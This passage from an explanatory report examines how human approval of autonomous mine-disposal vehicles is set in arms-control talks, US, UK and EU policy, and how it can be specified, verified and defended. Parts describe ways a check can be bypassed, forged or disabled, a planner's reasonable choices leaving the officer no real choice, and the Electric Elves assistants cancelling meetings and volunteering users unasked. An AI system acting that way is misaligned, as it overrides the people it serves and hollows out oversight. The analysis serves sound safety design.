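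The chair's second interpretation distinguishes between people choosing a specific group of targets in advance, such as a particular enemy formation, and people giving the system a category and letting it decide which objects belong. Setting a category does not take the system outside the definition. An officer who marks seven contacts on a chart and orders their destruction has chosen a specific group, whereas one who authorises the destruction of "any moored mine in this channel" has set a category, and the vehicle still selects the targets.

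#### Human judgement without approval of each attack

The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what the negotiators meant by human judgement and control. It proposed that states:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
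- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself

None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack. The draft refers to the number of engagements a weapon "can undertake autonomously", which would make little sense if each engagement needed approval. Its controls apply mainly before launch, but they include a power to stop the weapon afterwards.

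The adopted report still requires control and human judgement, but some of the draft's wording changed. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks, though the organisation considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

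Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person had authorised earlier. Other states need not accept Türkiye's reading, but it fits the December draft well.

#### The November review conference

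The CCW works by consensus, so one objecting state can block a decision. Its members ended their review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they instead told the expert group to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. They will decide afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

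News reports differ about who blocked formal negotiations. JURIST and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) name both the United States and Russia, while *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Russia. The UN talks had produced no binding rule on autonomous weapons by December 2026. The general laws of war still apply, including the duties to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

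### What states and campaigners want

Nearly everyone in the talks, including Russia, supports some human role. They disagree about whether a treaty should define that role and add limits beyond those in existing law.

Austria wants a binding protocol to "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the September preparations, records Austria's delegate arguing that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Austria fears that separate national interpretations would undermine international law, and it expected that another round of discussion would resolve nothing without a clear aim. Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also pressed for a protocol.

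The number of states supporting such an effort has grown. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, more than 70 supported the elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the November conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. That category is broader, so the last figure isn't directly comparable with the first two.

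The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants limits that the experts' text lacks. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, or that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. A weapon set to attack the bus might strike after it had become a protected object again. A tank's status is much less likely to change in this way. After the November conference, the ICRC (2026) said that it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

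The United States objects to the term "human control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States argued that the term is new, that the laws of war do not require it, and that states interpret it differently. It preferred to set out the existing legal requirements in detail, along with specific measures to help armed forces meet them. At the review conference, it favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions.

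Russia considers human control an important way to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide how to exercise it. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and believes autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Britain and China took less definite positions in the September preparations. Britain wanted a new mandate that could win broad support and preserve the consensus, and China wanted one that every party could accept.

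The American objection has some merit, because a treaty phrase that each state interprets for itself would not restrain any of them. It applies less to the Red Cross committee's proposals, because states could agree not to build autonomous weapons that target people without first agreeing on what "control" means. Whether such a ban is wise is a separate question. The committee's proposed limits on attacking objects would still not require an officer to approve each attack.

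### Does destroying a mine count as using force?

The texts on autonomous weapons were not written with mine disposal in mind, and they leave its status unclear. Directive 3000.09 excludes mines and unexploded ordnance, but both exclusions concern the weapons themselves and don't mention the vehicles that destroy them.

The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so a vehicle that only searches can choose its own route. Munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance through a wire, are excluded too. This exclusion may cover some disposal vehicles that carry a charge to the mine under an operator's control. A system like Britain's Mako, whose operators choose the mine and fire the charge, would be semi-autonomous at most under the American definitions.

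It is difficult to classify a vehicle that finds a mine and blows it up without asking for authorisation. If it is an autonomous weapon, senior officials would probably have to review it, because a mine lying on the seabed doesn't fit the exceptions for defence against sudden attack. There are good reasons to call it a weapon. The charge is an explosive that destroys an enemy's military equipment, and US doctrine uses "target" for objects as well as people. The directive is also meant to prevent failures that lead to unintended engagements, such as a charge going off beside a diver. A navy could argue that the vehicle carries a demolition tool and is removing a hazard, but it would be safer to treat the vehicle as a weapon and ask the department for a ruling.

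The UN definition's phrase about loss of life raises a different problem, because nobody normally dies when a vehicle destroys a mine on an empty seabed. The chair's emphasis on capability suggests that the definition still covers the vehicle, since the same charge could kill a diver. But a vehicle that can recognise only mines can't choose a diver as its target, and it would be odd to call it a lethal weapon because of an accident it might cause. The December 2025 draft expressly included *lethal* weapons that can also be used just to destroy objects, but that doesn't settle whether a system meant only for objects is covered.

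Several machines may also count as one weapon. EJIL: Talk! points out that the adopted definition covers technology "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. An unarmed search vehicle that sends a mine's position to a separate disposal vehicle might therefore be part of a weapon system and need a legal review.

In wartime, destroying an enemy's mine is arguably an "attack", which the laws of war define as an act of violence against the adversary. If it is, the commander would have to take precautions to protect nearby civilians. If a navy clears a mine left over from the Second World War, there is no adversary, so those rules don't apply, though ordinary safety law may. The 1907 Hague convention on submarine mines requires its parties to remove mines after a war, but it doesn't specify who must approve a detonation.

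The table shows what the policies would require at each step if a navy treated an autonomous disposal vehicle as a weapon.

| Step | Directive 3000.09 | British policy | UN elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing, if the vehicle is unarmed and separate | JSP 936 applies to any AI | Possibly a legal review, if the vehicle feeds a weapon |
| Classify and identify | Testing, if the software is part of the weapon | Risk assessment, testing and trained users | The system may fall outside if a person must identify the target |
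| Fire the charge | Appropriate human judgement; senior review if the vehicle selects the mine | Context-appropriate human involvement | Control and human judgement |
| Declare the area safe | Nothing | JSP 936 applies to any AI | Nothing |

None of the entries for firing the charge requires an officer to approve each detonation, so a navy that wants this has to write the rule itself. The last row also contains little, although declaring an area safe is another critical step. On land, the mine action standards partly fill this gap with their rules for releasing cleared ground.

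### Civil systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act addresses human oversight directly. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, including some that sort job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or serve as safety components in regulated products. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

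- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so giving an untrained employee a stop button would not be enough.

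Article 14 mostly concerns the power to intervene. It doesn't generally require the system to wait for approval, so a company could let software reject loan applications automatically if a suitable person could oversee and reverse its decisions. Other laws, including EU data protection law, may restrict such decisions. In Miller's terms, the article usually requires something closer to Override than to Approval.

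The exception is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" is important. Suppose that each reviewer would accept 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 1%, but if the second person copies the first, the rate stays at 10%. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person requirement where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, which weakens it where a false match may do the most harm.

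Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed that year as part of the Digital Omnibus package postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including biometric identification. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys, the date is 2 August 2028.

The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them, so Article 14 doesn't cover a European navy's mine-hunting software. If a charity uses the same software to clear farmland, the military exclusion no longer applies, but Article 14 covers the software only if it counts as high-risk. Humanitarian mine clearance isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the software's status would depend on whether it was a safety component of a regulated product. A program that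 helps a charity decide which fields are safe could easily fall outside both the military rules and Article 14.

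## How is an authorisation requirement written and enforced?

Engineers have to define what counts as an approval before they can build a vehicle that waits for one. Suppose a navy wants an officer to approve every detonation, but writes only the rule "A human must approve neutralisation." A vehicle could follow this rule to the letter even if a technician gave the approval, an officer approved the whole day's detonations in advance, or the vehicle destroyed a mine next to the one the officer had approved.

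### What an approval should contain

The table lists the details that an approval needs, with invented entries for a single mine.

| Detail | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The duty mine warfare officer, in person | An unqualified person or another program approves |
| Which action | Detonating one charge | The vehicle treats permission to approach as permission to fire |
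| Which object | Contact 14 | The vehicle destroys a different object |
| Where | A stated position, give or take 8 metres | The vehicle gives the wrong object the label "14" |
| On what evidence | Two sonar images and a camera image | The vehicle fires although newer images show a rock |
| For how long | 10:05 to 10:15, for one attempt | The vehicle uses a morning approval in the afternoon |
| How to withdraw it | A cancel command, which works until the firing signal | The officer has second thoughts but can't act on them |
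| What voids it | A boat or diver within 600 metres; movement of the object; a change of vehicle or software | The vehicle fires in a situation that the officer never considered |

An authorisation requirement should name a human role as the approver and state whether the person who holds it may delegate. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) uses "command entity" for a human with authority over an uncrewed system. A "control entity" can be a person or software, and it can transfer its authorisation to another control entity at any time. An "operator" is a human control entity. Under these definitions, if a navy required "an authorised control entity" to approve each detonation, one program could satisfy the rule by approving another program's request.

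The vehicle's estimated position may also be too imprecise to show which object it has reached. Suppose two objects lie 12 metres apart and the estimate can be wrong by 8 metres. When the vehicle is beside the second object, it may calculate that it is only 4 metres from the first. It should therefore also compare its camera images with those the officer approved.

How long an approval should last depends on how quickly the situation can change. A boat travelling at 20 knots covers 600 metres in about a minute, so an officer who gives a ten-minute approval can't know that the area will stay empty. Either something has to keep watching for boats and void the approval if one appears, or the approval has to expire much sooner.

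An approval that lasts until the officer cancels it is dangerous if the cancellation might not arrive. Short approvals that the officer has to renew are safer, because they expire on their own when the link fails. The rule should also specify the latest point at which the officer can cancel. If the vehicle triggers an explosion with a 30-minute timer that nobody can stop, the officer has to approve starting the timer.

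### A precondition and a property

Engineers can turn these details into a precondition, a test that the vehicle must pass before it acts. The vehicle may fire at object *m* at time *t* only if it holds an approval that:

- comes from a person with the authority to give it
- covers firing at *m*, in the place where *m* now appears to be
- rests on evidence that newer observations haven't contradicted
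- has started and hasn't expired at time *t*
- nobody has used or withdrawn, and no change in the situation has voided

An approval that meets all these conditions is *valid*. The same rule can then serve as a property of the whole system:

□ (*fire*(*m*) → *valid*(*m*))

The square means "at every moment" and the arrow means "only if". The formula means that the system never fires at an object without a valid approval for that object at that moment.

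The precondition is an instruction to one piece of software, whereas the property is a claim about everything that could set off the mine. The property can therefore be false even if the software tests the precondition correctly, for example if a test button on the hull also fires the charge. *Fire* also has to cover every method of exploding the mine, or the vehicle could bypass the rule by using a different method.

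A supplier could satisfy the property with a vehicle that rejects every approval and never fires, so the specification must also require a vehicle that holds a valid approval to eventually fire or report why it hasn't. Computer scientists call a requirement that something bad never happens a *safety property*, and a requirement that something good eventually happens a *liveness property*.

### Three places to put the check

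The simplest place for the check is in the planner, the software that decides what the vehicle does next. The planner can then request approval early and do other work while it waits. But if a bug makes the planner skip the check, nothing else stops the charge.

A separate checking layer sits between the planner and the equipment and blocks any command that breaks the rules. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* describes one for armed robots. If the planner proposes an attack that violates a constraint, the governor blocks it, notifies the planner so that it can look for another plan, and tells the operator about the possible violation. Such a checker can be much simpler than the planner, and therefore easier to test, because it only has to judge plans, not invent them.

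A physical interlock is a device that prevents the action whatever the software does, such as a firing circuit that stays open until a person turns a key. Britain's Defender-Viper has something similar, since its operator detonates the charge through a cable. But a key doesn't limit the detonation to the mine the officer approved. If the officer turns it for contact 14 and the vehicle has attached its charge to contact 15, the charge will still go off.

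The table shows whether each check would stop a wrongful detonation if it were the only one on the vehicle.

| Failure | Planner | Checking layer | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug makes the planner skip the check | No | Yes | Yes, unless the key is already turned |
| An attacker controls all the vehicle's software | No | No | Yes, unless the key is already turned |
| The approval expires before the vehicle fires | Yes | Yes | No, if the key is still turned |
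| The interlock's switch sticks in the closed position | Yes | Yes | No |
| The vehicle mistakes one mine for another | No | No | No, if the person relies on the vehicle's report |

A vehicle with all three checks could survive most of these failures. But the checks might not catch the error if the vehicle mistook one mine for another, because they would all rely on the same wrong information. The operator could guard against this by requesting a new close-range image and comparing it with the approved one before turning the key.

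### Mission orders for robots at sea

Don Brutzman and his colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School have developed a way to write authorisation requirements into a robot's orders, which they describe in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision*. Their method is based on how navies give orders to crews. A commander who will be out of contact with a ship gives its crew a list of tasks, limits on how to do them, and instructions for what to do if something goes wrong.

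A mission in this method is a set of goals. Each goal ends in success, failure or the imminent violation of a constraint, and the orders specify which goal comes next in each case. The group's earlier design had only the first two outcomes. The researchers added the third because a robot that stops to avoid violating a constraint may need to do something different from one that has failed.

The main example is an underwater vehicle that searches two areas, takes an environmental sample, meets another vehicle and returns. Some constraints apply to the whole mission, such as keeping the vehicle's navigation accurate enough. Others apply to particular goals, such as the requirement that, until it heads home, the vehicle must stay either at least 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep.

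A constraint can also require human permission. The orders for destroying a mine might read:

- Goal: neutralise contact 14.
- Constraint: the vehicle holds a valid approval for contact 14.
- On success: inspect the result.
- On failure: move away and report the fault.
- If the constraint is about to be violated: stop, move away and request a new approval.

The constraint has to hold the whole time the vehicle is pursuing the goal, so an approval that expires during the final approach stops the vehicle even though it was valid at the start. A person or the vehicle's sensors must also be able to determine whether each constraint is true or false. "Don't cause excessive harm" is too vague to check. Human authorisation helps because the officer makes the difficult judgement and the vehicle only has to check whether a valid approval exists.

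The group writes orders in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured format that both people and machines can read. One search order specifies a rectangle of 500 metres by 3,000 metres and a required detection probability of 0.8, but the vehicle chooses the route.

Software then checks the orders against a *mission execution ontology*, a formal vocabulary with rules about how missions, goals, constraints and vehicles relate. Under these rules, a navy can't assign a mission to a vehicle unless the vehicle can carry out every goal and recognise every constraint in the mission. A vehicle that couldn't tell whether an approval had expired would therefore be ineligible for the orders above. But the researchers had trouble expressing the rule about constraints in their chosen computer language, because it requires the vehicle to recognise all of them, and they left the problem for further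 work.

For testing, a person can play the part of the robot. The program announces each goal, and the tester types whether it succeeded, failed or ran into a constraint. In one run, the tester reported a constraint at every goal, and the mission went from the first search to the rendezvous, then to the return home, then to an abort. The top level of the mission is not allowed to contain loops, so a tester can try every path. Five goals with three outcomes each allow at most 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and fewer when paths skip goals, as many do.

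The lower levels are harder to test because a search program may have to loop and backtrack in ways that depend on the terrain, and nobody can test it on every seabed. The group therefore uses a time limit, so that a search that would never end becomes an ordinary failure. The top-level orders already specify what to do after a failure.

The Naval Postgraduate School's vehicles carried out missions in the open ocean but did not use the third outcome, and the evidence for the handling of constraints comes mainly from simulation. The school's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* sets out the principle that validated orders can give commanders confidence that robots "will not do what they are forbidden to do". Validation can show that the orders are consistent and that the vehicle should be able to follow them, but not that the vehicle will detect a diver.

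### Approvals under deception

An enemy may try to trick the robot or forge the approval. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a project that the missile manufacturer Raytheon funded, applied the method to four naval scenarios: rescuing a sailor who fell overboard, following a lifeboat, fighting pirates, and responding to a decoy.

In the decoy scenario, an enemy makes a hospital ship emit the electronic signals of a warship. In one version, a swarm of robots reacts immediately and attacks friendly or neutral shipping, which is a war crime. In the other, the orders prevent an automatic counterattack. A human has to confirm whether the contact is a friend, an enemy, neutral or unknown, and the robots also need authorisation to use lethal force. The researchers wrote both versions, so the comparison illustrates the method but doesn't measure how well it works.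 Separating identification from the decision to attack is still useful. In mine hunting, an officer who has to answer "Is this a mine?" before "Should we destroy it now?" can't give a single yes that hides doubts about the first question.

Brutzman and colleagues also propose protecting orders and replies with encryption and digital signatures. A signature lets the vehicle check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The expiry time and the limit of one attempt stop an enemy from recording a genuine approval and reusing it the next day, which a signature alone would not prevent. The researchers suggest that a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter unnoticed, might help reveal missing messages.

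One recommendation is that navies qualify robots for particular missions, much as they qualify sailors. The proposed scale has four levels. A robot at the lowest level may perform rescues close to its human commander. A robot needs the highest level to use lethal force where an enemy is actively trying to deceive it, and even then a human must confirm the target's classification.

### Limits on every part of the system

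*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* gives each part of a system an "authorised power" and spreads the checking throughout the system. It uses a hierarchical architecture called 4D/RCS, originally designed for military uncrewed vehicles. A human team leader is at the top, followed by the human-machine interface, a task manager, the managers of individual tasks, and the people, machines and computers that do the work. Each part, or node, reports to only one node above it.

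A node handles a new task as follows:

1. It checks that the task is within its authorised power.
2. It predicts the consequences of several plans.
3. It ranks the plans against the goals it has received.
4. It checks whether it may carry out the chosen plan, and considers another if it may not.
5. If it may not carry out any of them, it switches to a fail-safe plan and informs the node above.

The architecture allows nodes to use machine learning, even though the results may be hard to predict. A node ranks a learning program's plan alongside its other options, and the plan must pass the same authorisation check as they do. The team leader can inspect the information behind any decision but doesn't have time to do so for every decision, so the paper provides triggers for referring critical actions.

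The fourth step lets a node bypass the person, just as planning software can by avoiding plans that wait for approval. A node that is allowed to move objects but not detonate them might tow a live mine out of the channel, and the leader may never learn that the node had ranked another plan higher. A designer could prevent this by adding a trigger that contacts the leader whenever the top-ranked plan needs permission.

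The architecture also depends on giving people enough time to decide. The paper acknowledges that the time they need will be hard to measure when tasks keep moving between people and machines.

### Checking every decision the program could make

Ordinary testing covers only some of the situations a vehicle might meet. Model checking uses software to search every possible run of a program, or of a simplified model of it, for violations of a stated property.

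*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) applies the technique to the agent, the program that makes a system's high-level choices. Separate control software handles continuous work such as steering. The agent has explicit beliefs, goals and plans, so engineers can ask what it believed when it chose an action. One property for a search-and-rescue robot is that if it believes it has found a trapped person, it will eventually either believe that the person is free or intend to free them.

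For a mine-disposal vehicle, the property might be that the agent never fires at an object unless it believes it holds a valid approval for that object. Engineers list the information that could reach the agent, and the model checker tries every combination. With three yes-or-no inputs (whether an approval has arrived, whether it has expired, and whether the object matches it), there are eight combinations at each step and 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sequences over four steps.

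Suppose also that the programmer made the agent check the approval at the start of its final approach but not again before firing. In one of the 4,096 sequences, the approval expires during the approach, so the agent fires without a valid approval. A test team that always used quick approaches might never see this error, but the model checker would find it and show the steps that led to it.

Dennis and colleagues can run their checks on the agent's actual program, which avoids the risk that a simplified model differs from the real code. This is typically much slower than checking a model. They keep the task manageable by leaving out the physics of the outside world and letting the inputs arrive in any combination. Some combinations may be impossible in practice, so the checker can report errors that would never occur. Engineers can exclude those combinations by adding assumptions, which they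 must state explicitly.

Leaving out the world weakens the guarantee. The method proves that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be bad, but not that nothing bad ever happens. The researchers state that their guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its effects. A vehicle could pass the check and still destroy the wrong object because it accepted a forged approval or misjudged its position. The proof also doesn't cover a firing command that reaches the charge without going through the agent.

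### Who can actually make it happen?

Wu, Wang and Zhang, of the Chinese security company Havenlon, describe a way to look for such routes in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (August 2026). Their framework starts with an action and works backwards to find every group of parties that could cause it, with or without permission.

An analyst first groups a system's components into *trust domains*. Components belong to the same domain if one party controls them or if a single breach would compromise them all. The analyst then lists every known route to the action that requires authorisation, including software updates, password recovery and emergency overrides, and works out which domains each route needs. This gives the smallest groups of domains that could make the action happen.

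The paper's example is a device that produces digital signatures. Normally, one domain has to send a command and another has to accept it. But a third domain, which controls updates and maintenance, can install maintenance software and produce a signature alone.

A mine-disposal vehicle could have the same problem:

- Normal route: the mission team's software requests a detonation, the officer approves it, and the firing controller sets off the charge.
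- Maintenance route: a contractor loads test software onto the firing controller, and the test software sets off the charge.

The mission team and the officer can cause a detonation only by acting together, but the contractor can cause one alone through the maintenance route, which bypasses the officer's approval. A diagram of the normal workflow would look reassuring because that workflow always includes the approval, but it would leave out the maintenance route.

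Blocking that route might not be enough. Wu and colleagues give four ways a party can defeat a check, and the examples below apply them to the vehicle.

| What the party can do | Example |
|---|---|
| Alter the check | An update changes the maximum length of an approval from ten minutes to ten days |
| Satisfy the check alone | The mission software holds the officer's signing key and can produce an approval itself |
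| Disable the check | A setting makes the check accept every request |
| Bypass the check | Test software fires the charge without consulting it |

These tests also show why adding approvers or hardware may achieve little. If any two of three officers can approve a detonation but one administrator can reset all three passwords, the administrator can produce both approvals. The paper also compares versions of a system that all contain the same interlock. In one, diagnostic software bypasses it. In another, commands still pass through the interlock, but somebody has altered it so that it can't block them. A wiring diagram that shows an interlock doesn't rule out either problem.

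The framework treats control over records as a separate matter. If the people who can fire the charge can also delete the record of an officer's refusal and decide which log is official, an inquiry may never discover the refusal. Even if the approval worked properly on every other occasion, nobody could establish this from the records.

In a model of Havenlon's own protocol, the normal route needs five trust domains, but replacing a certificate reduces this to three. The analysis leaves open whether any route in a deployed system could avoid the final check. The other cases are invented comparisons, which show that the method can distinguish between designs but not how often real systems have these faults.

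The analysis covers only the routes on its list, so it will miss a test port that nobody knows about. The framework also identifies only parties with the power to cause the action, so engineers need an ordinary fault analysis to find causes that nobody controls, such as a short circuit. It can be acceptable for one party to have sole control. For example, a navy might want a technician to be able to fire a charge during a test on land, as long as the navy knows about that power and removes it before the vehicle goes to sea.

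### When the approval comes too late

A system can pass all these checks and still leave the officer with almost nothing to decide. Suppose that there are several ways to deal with a suspected mine: destroy it, send another vehicle for a better look, or mark it and route ships around it. The vehicle is free to manage its own equipment and battery, and its planning software makes a series of reasonable choices:

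1. It leaves its marker buoy behind to make room for another charge.
2. It uses most of its battery to reach the object quickly.
3. It sends the only other camera vehicle to the far end of the channel.
4. It reports that the channel should be open by noon, and a convoy sets off.

At 11:50, the vehicle requests permission to fire. The officer can say no, but the ships are coming, nobody can take a better look in time, and there is no buoy to mark the danger. None of the four choices needed approval or was a critical step by itself, but together they largely settled the decision that the navy had reserved for the officer.

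This is a problem of composition, in which each step can follow its own rules while the steps together defeat the rules' purpose. Checking the property □ (*fire*(*m*) → *valid*(*m*)) doesn't detect it, because the officer's approval is genuine and valid. Limiting the authorised power of every node doesn't necessarily prevent it either, since each choice may be within the limits of the node that made it.

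The framework from Wu and colleagues would probably miss this too, because it counts a party as independent if that party can make its own decision, and the officer can still refuse. But that independence has little practical value if the mission software chose the object, the images and the moment, and left only one workable plan.

One solution is to require that alternatives still be available when the vehicle requests approval. For example, the vehicle must make the request while it still has enough battery to wait for 30 minutes and return, and while ships can still take another route. Engineers can check this requirement in the same way as an expiry time. It would force the planner to allow for the officer's refusal and keep some resources in reserve for it.

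Another solution is to move the approval earlier or add another one. In the example, the important decision may have been to announce that the channel would open at noon. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* suggests that when a learning system ranks the options, the next level up may need to confirm the ranking before anyone acts on it. An officer who sees the ranking can object to the plan while other plans are still possible.

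The request can also show how the choice became so narrow. It could list the alternatives that the software rejected, explain why, and state what the vehicle will do if the officer refuses. If the vehicle will just ask again every two minutes until the officer agrees, the officer can delay the detonation but can do little to prevent it.

A vehicle that keeps a buoy, spare battery power and a second camera available will clear fewer mines in a day. A navy can't keep every alternative open, so it has to decide which ones an officer must still have when the approval request arrives, and write them into the specification along with the approval requirement.

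## What should the system do when no one can answer in time?

A rule that a vehicle must get an officer's approval before it fires is incomplete unless it also specifies what the vehicle does if no answer comes. The vehicle may be out of range underwater, where radio hardly carries, an enemy may jam the link, or the officer may be busy. In *HECTOR*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated one operator supervising 80 robots that completed 450 subtasks. If one in ten of those subtasks had needed a two-minute approval, the operator would have spent an hour and a half on approvals.

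The vehicle often can't determine why it has received no answer. Its request may have been lost, the officer may still be thinking, or an enemy may have blocked the reply. An automatic acknowledgement helps a little by showing that the request arrived, but it can get lost too. The designer therefore needs a default action that is acceptable whatever the cause.

### What each default action risks

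| Default action | What the vehicle does | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Stays near the mine and keeps asking | The battery runs down, the vehicle drifts, or an enemy finds it |
| Retreat | Returns to a safe place or to where it can communicate | It has to find the object again, and may find a different one |
| Mark the spot and continue elsewhere | Records the position or leaves a buoy, then does other work | The buoy drifts, people forget the mine, or the vehicle uses up the battery power it needed to return |
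| Proceed | Fires the charge | It destroys the wrong object or kills a diver, and nobody has checked |

Waiting, retreating and marking all leave the mine in place, so the officer can still decide later. A ship may hit the mine in the meantime, but people can usually reduce that danger by keeping ships away.

Even stopping takes engineering, because a walking robot that loses power may fall over, and an underwater vehicle that switches off its motors may drift into the mine. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports tests in which researchers cut off communication with a humanoid robot in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time.

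Designers of software controls tend to make the system refuse the action. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a safeguard for robots controlled by language models, rejects ordinary mission actions if their authorisation has expired or the software can't check it. This makes the robot less useful when the network or the robot's clock fails, so the design authorises a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position and asking for help. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for AI agents, recommends refusing an action when a request for human approval times out. If the system has put the action on hold to gather more information and time runs out, the specification requires refusal.

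Some dangers arise too quickly for the system to consult a person. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes that automatic protection handle collisions and loss of balance, and that people make the decisions that allow them enough time to respond. It also recommends that a machine handing over a decision state how much time remains. A mine-disposal vehicle could also state what it will do if the officer doesn't answer in that time.

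### Why a default of proceeding leaves only a veto

Suppose a navy requires an officer to approve every detonation, but lets the vehicle fire if ten minutes pass without an answer. The officer then has only a veto, so in Miller's terms the step has moved from Approval to Override. If the link has failed completely, the officer can't send a veto.

The difference can be large. Suppose the vehicle makes 100 requests, five of which concern objects that aren't mines. The officer answers 60% of requests in time, and catches 80% of the errors among those. If silence means no, an average of 0.6 wrong detonations go ahead. If silence means yes, the average is 2.6, because the vehicle also destroys the two harmless objects that nobody answered about. (These figures are invented.)

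Jamming widens the difference further. If an enemy blocks every message, a vehicle that refuses by default destroys nothing, while one that proceeds by default makes all five mistakes. But refusing by default also lets the enemy keep the channel closed by jamming. A navy might decide that it can't accept that, but it should then plan for a veto that may fail and not describe the arrangement as human approval.

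### Letting the rest of the mission continue

Waiting is less disruptive if other work can continue. The AARM specification holds back any action that depends on the blocked one and lets independent actions proceed. While a decision on contact 14 is pending, a second vehicle can search the next strip of seabed, but nobody should declare the channel open.

In *MOSAIC*, Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement with a team of robots and one operator in a Swiss quarry that stood in for the moon. The robots chose their own tasks from a shared list of places to explore or measure. Choosing the exact spot for a measurement took expert judgement, so a robot that reached a rock sent back a picture. A scientist chose the spot, and the operator adjusted the position of the robot's arm. While a robot waited for this input, it stopped choosing new tasks for itself, but the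 other robots carried on.

The team had five robots, but water damage disabled one before the 40-minute final run. The team completed 14 of 17 scientific measurements. Its autonomy ratio was 86%, meaning that the operator's steering and troubleshooting made up only 14% of the robot time that the measure counts. The operator was nevertheless busy for 78.2% of the run (31.4% steering robots, 27.3% monitoring and 19.5% troubleshooting). If a request had arrived at a random moment, the operator would usually have been busy already.

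The robots spent 52% of their time not carrying out tasks. Excluding one robot whose software wrongly recorded much of its work as planning, the figure was 37.8%. Oberacker and colleagues don't report separately how long the robots waited for the operator, so the trial doesn't show how much time the arrangement saved. The trial also tested how the system handles a busy operator more than how it handles a lost connection. The robots claim their tasks through a central station, and the researchers left operation during long communication blackouts to future work.

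### The office assistant that ran out of time

A fixed time limit on waiting for an answer can fail, even though it seems a reasonable compromise between waiting forever and never asking. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011, first published in a journal in 2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe describe how one failed in their own office. "Adjustable autonomy" means that a system can change how much it decides for itself, usually by passing decisions to a person and sometimes by taking them back.

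Their research group at the University of Southern California used a system called Electric Elves, which gave each person a software assistant named Friday. Friday could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time.

The first version learned from its user's choices which decisions to make alone and which to pass on. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room with no idea whether the user was coming. The researchers then gave the user five minutes to answer, after which Friday decided for itself. This worked better, but it still led to some dramatic failures:

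- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give, again after the time limit expired.

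A five-minute limit suited people at their desks, who took about five minutes on average to answer. On a handheld device they took an hour, and they needed about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If a waiting question is equally likely to be answered in any given minute, as the researchers assumed, 63% of answers from the desk arrive within five minutes, compared with 8% from the handheld device and 0.2% of those about presentations. Friday had also asked because its own judgement was poor, and waiting did not improve that judgement.

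#### Planning the whole sequence

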